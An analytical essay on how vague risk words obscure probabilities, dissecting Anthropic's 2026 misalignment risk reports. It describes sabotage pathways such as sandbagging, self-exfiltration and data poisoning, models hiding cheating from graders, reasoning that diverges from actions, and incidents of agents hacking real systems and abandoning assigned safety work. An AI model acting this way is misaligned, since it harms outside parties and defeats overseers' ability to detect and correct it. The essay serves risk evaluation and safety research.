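In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled a 1951 estimate in which his office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what this meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his own colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

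Later experiments found the same problem among the public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" in a published table as a probability below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each conveyed. The answers were generally much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even among volunteers who could see the table. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with 25 samples from 24 countries and found the same tendency towards 50%.

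The gap can be much larger for rare events. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, questioned 120 heart patients who were taking statins. Some read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect, and others read its actual frequency, 0.04%. The patients who saw the word put the chance at 18% on average, and those who saw the number put it at 2.1%. So a company that writes "very low" may frighten some readers more than it means to.

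The severity of an event also changes how people read the word. In three experiments, Harris and Corner (2011) found that people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe than when it was neutral (*Communicating Environmental Risks*). *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) offers the explanation that when a doctor says a patient will "possibly" go deaf, some people assume the doctor is softening bad news and raise their estimate. But Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people also adjust for how common they think the event is (*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*). An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe, which would raise a reader's estimate, but it has never happened, which would lower it. A developer can't predict which effect will be stronger for a given reader.

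None of these experiments tested regulators reading AI risk reports. Regulators have more practice with such language than heart patients do, but Kent's colleagues also had more practice and still interpreted the same phrase differently.

### How ranked tables can misorder risks

Organisations often try to make risk words more consistent by using a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood band and a severity band into one overall rating. The coding agent's semi-quantitative claim is based on this kind of table.

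Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose a "low" likelihood means below 1 in 1,000 a year, a "medium" likelihood means above that, and a "major" loss means any loss over $100 million. If the matrix rates a medium likelihood of a major loss as high risk and a low likelihood of a major loss as moderate risk, then a loss just over $100 million can get a higher rating than a far larger loss that is only slightly less likely.

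| | Chance per year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1 in 500 | $200 million | High | $400,000 |
| Hazard B | 1 in 2,000 | $8 billion | Moderate | $4 million |

Hazard B has ten times the expected loss of the other hazard but gets a lower rating. Its likelihood falls just below a category boundary, and the matrix classes both losses as "major" even though Hazard B's is 40 times larger.

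Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. They do worst when the more severe hazards are also less likely. Cox called them "worse than useless" in that case, because choosing at random could give better decisions. AI developers face much the same problem, because they think the harms they worry about most are also the least likely. A top severity band with no upper limit would cover everything from a thousand deaths to human extinction.

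### Anthropic's ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's current safety policy. It rated four catastrophic risks, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage: a model uses its access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" |
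| Automated research: AI speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power, or does so while pursuing dangerous aims | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons: a model helps individuals or small groups obtain them | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New chemical and biological weapons: a model helps better-resourced groups create them | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

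The table does not support reliable comparisons between the four risks. Anthropic did not explain whether it deliberately left the words "but not negligible" out of the rating for automated research, so the omission may not mean that this risk is the smallest. The rating for new weapons combines the size of the risk with the company's confidence, while the other three leave confidence out. Anthropic also used "low" both as a rating above "very low" in the table and as a description of all four risks in the summary underneath. The chapter on automated research calls that risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another.

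Anthropic's policy distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. For sabotage and automated research, Anthropic wrote that its rating applied to both. The two risks could easily differ by a factor of ten or more, particularly where rivals' models pose the same danger. So either Anthropic thought they were close, or its rating covers a wide range of risk levels.

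It is also unclear whether the sabotage rating describes the chance of successful sabotage or the chance of catastrophe that sabotage adds. In its footnotes, Anthropic gave the example of sabotage that makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely, and reasoned that the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2%, successful sabotage would raise it to 3%, and the chance of successful sabotage is 1 in 1,000. The risk of sabotage then adds only 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, though the first is 100 times the second.

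Anthropic did not put a number on the harm either. It used "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and left the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's to separate compliance documents.

The February report gives numbers elsewhere. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, just above 0.6, the threshold at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out parity with a junior researcher. In a trial of planning to acquire biological weapons, participants helped by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, scored 2.53 times as high as a control group, below the threshold of 2.8. Readers can see from these thresholds which test results Anthropic would have considered worrying, but the risk words have no equivalent thresholds.

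### The change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models several times, and its wording has shifted towards higher risk. The February rating was almost the same as the one Bowman and colleagues gave in October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low" again, but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July, raised the rating to "low".

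Anthropic chose a rating of "low" because it had become less certain, though it said its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the wording, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", and connects it with a series of cases in which models at several companies had escaped their tests. People inside Anthropic disagreed about the decision, with senior people on both sides.

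This is a legitimate reason to raise a rating. In the invented example at the start, a 1% chance of a flawed argument accounted for almost all of the overall risk, so raising that chance to 2% would double the overall risk even if the developer's own estimate stayed the same. But people who see only the words "very low" and "low" cannot tell whether the models became more dangerous, which calls for stronger safeguards, or the company came to trust its reasoning less, which calls for better evidence.

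Readers can still learn from the direction of the change. The same company thought its position on roughly the same risk had got worse, and it had more information than any outsider. It's hard to see why a company would exaggerate that, so the change deserves more weight than a reassuring rating would.

The size of the change is unknown. The risk might have risen by a fifth, crossing the boundary between two labels, or it might have risen twentyfold. The April rating shows that the label can stay the same while the risk grows, so much of the increase could have come before August. The comparison is also inexact, because the August report assessed newer models and described the category as misalignment in high-stakes settings, while the February report called it sabotage.

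For automated research, it is hard to tell even whether the risk went up or down. Anthropic's February table rated it "very low". METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were "low". That looks like an increase, but it could be a change of wording, because Anthropic had used "low" loosely in February. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold includes a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so outsiders could at least disagree about whether the company had reached it.

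### Whether any developer has defined the words

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that nobody has a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". He considers "very low" misleading at best and is inclined to call the risk "medium".

The two ratings may reflect a disagreement about the danger, and Mowshowitz does dispute several of Anthropic's arguments, but they could also stand for the same probability. If both sides put the chance of catastrophe in the next year at 1 in 500, Anthropic might call the risk low because a catastrophe probably won't happen, and Mowshowitz might call it medium because so many people would die if it did. Each side would have to give a rough number to show how far they disagree.

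The August report defines its terms more carefully than its predecessor. Its definitions section covers what counts as misalignment and when misalignment is pervasive, known or severe. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. The report's headings mostly follow this, using "low" for expected harm and "very unlikely" for the chance that a serious form of misalignment exists. But the definitions Mowshowitz goes through include no number for how much harm counts as low, and no unit such as deaths or dollars.

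Explaining one risk phrase with another doesn't help much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" with Anthropic's statement that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. "Significant" is just as open to interpretation as "very low".

Three other developers' frameworks also do not tie words such as "low" to a probability of harm, though two of them contain related numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no probability for that harm. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) sets limits on test results, for example that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Google DeepMind's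 *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its critical capability levels in words.

### Remedies and their costs

In 1964, Kent proposed a table that matched probability words to numbers, with "almost certainly not" meaning about 7%, give or take 5 points. American intelligence agencies now have an official table, in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. An AI developer could not just copy this table or the IPCC's, because their lowest bands are 1% to 5% and 0% to 1%. Few regulators would accept a 1% annual chance of catastrophe as "very low". European drug regulators define a "very rare" side effect as one that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. An AI developer would need bands for even lower probabilities, perhaps in tenfold steps down to 1 in 10 million.

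Readers also need to see the numbers beside the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence terms. Without a guide to the terms, an average of 32% of readings matched the official meaning. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. A link to the table of official meanings, or a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, made little difference. A definition in an appendix would therefore probably fail, so a company should write "very low (below 1 in 10,000 a year)" each time.

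The drawback is that the company must choose a band, and its evidence may not be enough to single one out. It could write that the risk might fall in any of three bands, which would be awkward to publish but more useful to a regulator than a single word.

Companies may fear that giving a wide range for a risk will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust, with 5,780 participants in total and one experiment run on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts such as unemployment figures either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Those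 were familiar statistics with fairly narrow ranges. A developer's range for catastrophic risk might run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and nobody knows how much that would reduce trust. But a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would at least learn that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether the risk was below the limit.

**Comparison with a familiar risk.** A developer could write that it considers a catastrophe less likely than, say, a major accident at a nuclear power station in the same year. People may find it easier to judge which of two events is more likely than to choose a number. However, the developer picks the comparison and can pick a flattering one. People also judge risks by more than the death toll. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity make a hazard seem worse, and an AI catastrophe is both dreaded and unfamiliar. The April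 rating compared the new model with the company's previous models, which avoids some of these problems but helps only if readers know how risky the previous models were.

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's August statement that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for catastrophe from automated research. That suggests its staff had different likelihoods in mind, which the company could have published. It already publishes staff estimates on other subjects. For the February report, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff how much Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity, and published the range of answers (30% to 700%) and the median (100%). It also asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months "with over 50% probability", which gave respondents a defined threshold.

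A similar survey about catastrophic risk would show whether "low" meant 1 in 100 to some authors and 1 in 100,000 to others. The answers would be opinions and might all be wrong in the same direction, since the authors share an employer and most of their evidence. Outsiders disagree widely too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave 0.38%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Employees may also hesitate to give a high figure if a court or a journalist could later trace it to them, so a company would probably have to collect the estimates anonymously.

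## Tracing the argument of a report that gives no numbers

A rating such as "low" is easier to judge when a reader can follow the argument behind it. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to more than 60 pages and gives no overall probability, but readers can follow its argument because Anthropic divided the risk into parts and attached a claim to almost every part. A reader can establish what the section covers, write out its structure, find the claim on which the others depend, sort the evidence by kind and list the limitations that the company admits. The reader can then replace the words with trial numbers to see which words matter most.

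### What the section covers

The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. Its misalignment section focuses on two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, the latter of which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2, so most outsiders cannot test the report's claims about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, after the cut-off, so customers already had a model outside the report's scope when the report came out in August. The gap was probably small in this case, since Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than a model it had already released.

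The harm in question is the kind that Anthropic used to call sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation on its own initiative. The report lists eight pathways from there to a catastrophe:

1. Holding back effort across safety research, which researchers call sandbagging
2. Sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
3. Planting hidden flaws in code to help later misaligned models
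4. Poisoning the training data of later models
5. Copying itself out of the company and operating on its own ("self-exfiltration")
6. Running inside the company for a long time without permission
7. Undermining research at other AI developers
8. Undermining decisions in major governments

The section excludes honest mistakes, such as careless code, as Anthropic's April report did. It also excludes future models, except where a current model might corrupt them.

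Excluding honest mistakes is debatable. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and he counts the episode as misalignment in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic's "low" rating therefore doesn't cover every way a model's behaviour could lead to catastrophe.

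Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles for Claude. A model can therefore be misaligned while everything it writes looks harmless. Mowshowitz passes on an example from the researcher Nate Soares in which an AI carelessly sets up a group of other agents that turn out to be misaligned. The first AI's mistake does not count as misalignment because it was only careless, although the damage could be the same as if it had been misaligned.

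### The formula and its words

Anthropic splits its total, the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and leads to harm along one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but leads to harm along some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose.

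Anthropic then divides covered risk by type of misalignment. Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if the situations that trigger it are rare enough for training and testing to miss them. For each type, the risk is a product of three factors:

covered risk = (P₁ × H₁ × U₁) + (P₂ × H₂ × U₂) + (P₃ × H₃ × U₃)

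P is the probability that this type of misalignment occurs. H is the catastrophic harm expected if it occurs and nobody prevents any of the harm. U is the fraction of that harm that remains unmitigated. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment.

| Part of the risk | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Fraction unmitigated (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
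| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No word given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low for P and H together (Claim 4) | See P | Low (Claim 5) |
| Uncovered | Low for the whole part (Claim 7) | | |
| Engineered | Low for the whole part (Claim 8) | | |

Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities. They are true by definition, so they provide no evidence that the risk is small, but they help a reader see which claims need strong evidence. Known misalignment has a probability close to 1, so its rating depends entirely on how much harm it would do and how much of that harm people would prevent. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic gives no verbal rating of the harm and claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", so the rating depends almost entirely on the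 claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

The addition also exposes a problem with the overall rating, because a sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic concludes that covered risk is "very low" but calls engineered risk "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the total must then be at least "low", even before allowing for the recent incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating. That is hard to reconcile with the company's view that its arguments probably still support "very low". Perhaps Anthropic chose the word "low" loosely in Claim 8, but the claims with the higher rating also have the least support. Claims 7 and 8 take up about two pages, compared with about 36 for Claims 1 to 6.

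On engineered risk, Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to plant a capable hidden flaw that survives training and escapes detection, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubts that the argument about motive is enough, because someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause much worse harm.

### The claim that the others depend on

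Claim 1, which does not appear in the formula, is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and oversee them. The company breaks this ability down into skills such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving revealing thoughts out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions.

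The claim matters because much of the argument has the form "we looked for misalignment and did not find it", which is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have shown signs. Finding no signs cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of 20 if a misaligned model would show them 95% of the time, but by only a tenth if it would show them 10% of the time.

A reader can see how far this dependence extends by asking how much of each claim would still hold if models did have strong covert capabilities.

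| Claim | How it relies on Claim 1 | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Nobody has seen a model hide worse aims behind its known misbehaviour | The misbehaviour on record, which was limited |
| 3: Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models and the latest tests would have revealed it | Arguments about what training tends to produce |
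| 4: Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Much the same as for Claim 3, with less confidence | The difficulty of causing a catastrophe at all |
| 5: Known and context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Staff would notice at least one of several attempts | Less frequent and more cautious use outside the company |
| 6: Pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Staff would notice the harm in time | Very little |
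| 7: The threat modelling is sufficient | For several pathways, staff would detect the attempt | The list of pathways |
| 8: Engineered misalignment poses a low risk | A planted flaw would be hard to hide | The argument about motive |

This makes Claim 1 the claim the section most depends on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The three factors in the formula are therefore not separate safeguards, because a model that was good at hiding would be more likely to have unknown misalignment, could do more harm with it, and would leave staff fewer chances to stop it.

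One incident gives a reason to doubt Claim 1. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. The environment contained clear evidence to the contrary, and Anthropic found the model's actions consistent with knowing it was on the real internet.

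This does not prove that Mythos 5 was hiding anything, since a model can fail to draw an obvious conclusion, and Mythos 5 had been told something false. But if a model's written reasoning can differ from the information it acts on, reading that reasoning is a less reliable way to learn what the model is doing. The risk report also discloses that Anthropic mistakenly let the grading process see some models' private reasoning during training. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at software engineers, explains that a model rewarded partly for its reasoning has an incentive to write reasoning that the grader will score highly.

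### What kind of evidence supports the claims

Anthropic supports Claim 1 mainly with tests in which models did poorly at the skills that hiding would require. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the test and do badly on purpose, so the results are most trustworthy if the claim is already true. Mowshowitz raises this objection but still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic told Axios that it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The review before a model's first internal use also has to rely mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions of that model.

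Claim 3 is supported partly by experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned across many situations. The models' misbehaviour was not subtle, so staff would probably notice if misalignment on that scale arose by accident. The company says it became less confident in this argument after the Hugging Face break-in.

Another experiment, still in progress at the time of the report, suggests that narrower misalignment would be harder to notice. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means. The model often cheated when a task involved a reward or a grader, and it often tried to hide the cheating when it learned that someone would check for it. On tasks without a grader, it looked fairly well behaved. It also cheated less on one set of coding tasks when the instructions described them as a test for cheating. A tester who used only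 those instructions would have underestimated the problem, which is a reason to be less sure of Claim 4 than of Claim 3.

Past experience supports both claims. Anthropic trained its current models in much the same way as earlier ones, and it never found severe pervasive misalignment in those. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control misaligned AI, published an argument about the April report that relies even more on prior expectations. Redwood suggests that models at this level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the alignment assessment finds, so the assessment adds little to the case for safety. If that is right, a reader should spend less time on the test results and more on whether the next model will resemble the last.

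Anthropic combines these kinds of evidence in Claim 3, and this step needs checking because the conclusion is stronger than any of its supports. The headline wording is "very unlikely", while two of the four sub-claims use "unlikely" (past models and the alignment assessment) and two use "somewhat unlikely" (the experiments and the training process). Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, takes "unlikely" as odds of 1 to 4, and takes "somewhat unlikely" as 1 to 2. Multiplying all four gives odds of 1 to 64, or a probability of about 1.5%. But the arguments from past models and from the alignment assessment both assume that misalignment would have been visible. If they are one piece of evidence, the odds are 1 to 16, and the probability is about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, but the fourfold difference comes only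 from counting the same evidence twice.

The rest is mostly judgement. Anthropic's staff judge that current models could not get everything right that a catastrophe along one of the eight pathways would require. They also judge that they have thought of the important pathways and could repair most damage. The first judgement has outside support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But that support will weaken as models improve. A summary of Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that the much weaker models of the time could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

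### The limitations and what would change the conclusion

Anthropic lists four limitations, each of which threatens a particular part of the argument. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, in which case the alignment assessment would reveal less. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would raise both P₃ and H₃.

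Mowshowitz considers the sudden change especially plausible. A model that accounts for the consequences of getting caught has a reason to wait until an attempt will probably succeed. It might therefore gain an ability well before first using it, and its record would show no attempts in the meantime.

The list of limitations would be more useful if Anthropic had said what evidence would change its mind. Readers can infer some of this from the structure of the argument. Claim 1 would be in doubt if staff found a model concealing something that the tests of covert skills should have caught. Claim 2 would fail if a model did serious damage while pursuing something other than its assigned task. Claim 3 would lose its strongest support if researchers secretly trained a misaligned model and it passed the alignment assessment.

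An incident soon provided evidence for checking Claim 2. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a test of its hacking skills. When Anthropic published the risk report, it said it had not yet examined the transcripts. It later examined them in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

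That is a rate of 21%. It comes from one unusual test and is not an estimate of P₁ for ordinary work, but it shows that known misalignment exists. The size of H₁ depends on what the model was trying to do. In the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September, the models kept trying to solve the exercise throughout, and the company described their actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. This partly supports Claim 2. However, when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. A model that will harm outsiders to finish an exercise is dangerous even without a hidden aim, and the harm it does will depend partly on the tasks people give it.

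### Putting numbers in place of the words

Trial numbers show how wide a range of results the report's wording allows. The figures here are illustrations, and Anthropic has endorsed none of them. They give expected harm as a fraction of one catastrophe, so 1 in 100 could mean a 1% chance of a full catastrophe or certain harm one-hundredth as large.

For known misalignment, P₁ is close to 1. If "low" means 10% for both of the other factors, the risk is

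1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

If "low" means 1%, the risk is

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Two readers can fairly take the same ordinary English word to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. Their estimates of the risk then differ by a factor of a hundred, because the argument uses the word for two probabilities that are multiplied together.

The other two types of misalignment need more assumptions. Suppose that "very low" means a tenth of "low", that pervasive misalignment would cause one full catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" leaves 40% of the harm.

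| Part of covered risk | If "low" means 10% | If "low" means 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unknown pervasive | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 1,700 |

The two columns differ in how the risk is divided as well as in its total. Pervasive misalignment accounts for a sixth of the covered risk if "low" means 10%, but two-thirds if it means 1%, because the lower figure shrinks only one of its factors and two for each of the other types. A company deciding where to spend its next year of safety research would want to know which share is closer to the truth, but it can't tell from the report's wording.

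Uncovered and engineered risk are harder to convert to numbers, because Anthropic applies "low" to each as a whole. If the word meant 1% there too, these two parts would add 1 in 50, far more than everything else in the right-hand column. Anthropic almost certainly did not mean that. It probably uses "low" for a much smaller number when describing a whole risk than when describing one factor, but a reader could confirm this only by asking Anthropic.

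The same exercise works one level down, on Claim 5.1, which concerns harm that people could still reverse. Anthropic supports this claim with a chain of four steps. A model that tries to cause harm will probably try several times. Many of those attempts will probably happen where Anthropic is watching. Staff will then probably detect at least one, after which they will probably be able to limit the harm. Each step assumes the one before it, so the probabilities multiply. Four steps at 80% give 0.8⁴, or 41%, which is too low to call "likely". Four steps at 95% give 81%. A U of 10% would require the chain to hold 90% of the time, so each step would need a probability of about 97%. A U of 1% would require about 99.7% at every step. The true U may be smaller than the chain suggests, since an attempt that nobody detects can still fail for other reasons. Still, a reviewer can now ask whether Anthropic's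 evidence supports 97% for each of the four steps, which is a better question than whether mitigation is "likely".

The September incidents give some idea of how well detection works, although they happened in tests rather than everyday internal use. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Mowshowitz notes that it searched only after the events at OpenAI. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The delay is evidence against the third step in the chain. The wide search is more encouraging, because it was large and could easily have found something worse.

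### What readers learn without a number, and where they object

Some of the most useful facts in the report are ones Anthropic had no obligation to publish. Mowshowitz rejects several of the report's arguments, but his opinion of the company improved moderately because it had disclosed so many of its own mistakes. These disclosures also let outsiders test particular sub-claims.

Claim 5.2, for example, is that widespread sandbagging on safety research would probably not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic argues that a moderate slowdown does no critical harm, that people would notice a severe one, and that its researchers are sceptical of what models produce. Elsewhere in the report, it describes a group of Claude agents working on a safety research task. One agent became uneasy about the task, stopped looking for new techniques, and recorded this decision in a shared notebook. Other agents then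 stopped too. The automated scores still looked normal, and three days passed before a person read the notebook. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes that human scepticism protects a project only if people inspect the work itself, which they do less as research speeds up.

The incident fits Claim 5.2 in one respect, since somebody noticed within days and no catastrophe followed. But the agents had written down their decision, and a model that lacks motivation for some kinds of work might have no plan to write down. Mowshowitz worries more about such a model than about deliberate sandbagging, which he thinks staff would eventually catch.

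Besides a rating, the report conveys a direction of change. In April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its mitigation work to keep risks low. The structure of the argument has also changed. Anthropic's February report began with prior expectations and the alignment assessment, whereas the August report begins with whether a model could defeat such an assessment. This suggests that the company no longer thinks a clean assessment is enough on its own.

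Readers have objected to most of the eight claims. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment would be unknown only if everyone had failed to detect it, and people seldom mitigate what they have not detected. He also questions the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, since the triggering context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which would be rare during evaluation and common afterwards. Anthropic says it would invest whatever resources were needed to mitigate hidden flaws in code. Mowshowitz asks it to commit in advance to what would trigger that spending.

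The case for Claim 7, that no important pathway is missing, is the weakest. Anthropic's argument is essentially that it thought carefully and found these eight. Bowman called the nine pathways in the 2025 pilot "representative", and a representative list need not be complete. Mowshowitz adds that a company's answers to eight dangers it chose itself reveal little about how it would handle a ninth. The events at OpenAI come close to being a ninth, since agents trying to learn about a test ended up damaging a training process, which didn't require anyone to have planned sabotage.

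Anthropic could test Claim 7 by asking outsiders to draw up their own list of pathways without seeing the company's. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If the outsiders named ten pathways and five of them matched Anthropic's eight, the estimated total would be 8 × 10 ÷ 5, or 16, and Anthropic would have found half. Even 16 would probably be too low, because pathways that one group finds hard to imagine are likely to be hard for the other to imagine too.

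## Judging how much confidence the argument earns

After writing out a developer's argument, a reviewer still has to decide how far to believe it, because any chance that the argument is wrong adds to the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula as the invented example at the start. The formula multiplies the risk if the argument is sound by the chance that it is sound, then adds the risk if it is unsound multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

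Experts who report a low probability of disaster have estimated only the risk if their argument is sound. The reviewer also has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk of disaster if it is.

Suppose a developer puts a risk at 1 in 10,000. The reviewer sees a 5% chance that a load-bearing claim is false, and thinks the risk would be 10% in that event. The overall risk is then

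0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0051, or about 0.5%

The total risk of 0.51% is about 50 times the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000. Even if the developer could show that the risk was zero whenever the claim held, the total would fall only to 0.50%. So a developer who writes "very low" instead of 1 in 10,000 leaves out the least important number in the calculation, as long as readers can still judge how likely the argument is to fail and what would happen if it did.

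### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Careful arguments fail fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

They also examined the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

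The argument did contain a flaw, which two researchers found after the collider had run for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk for the case where the argument fails.

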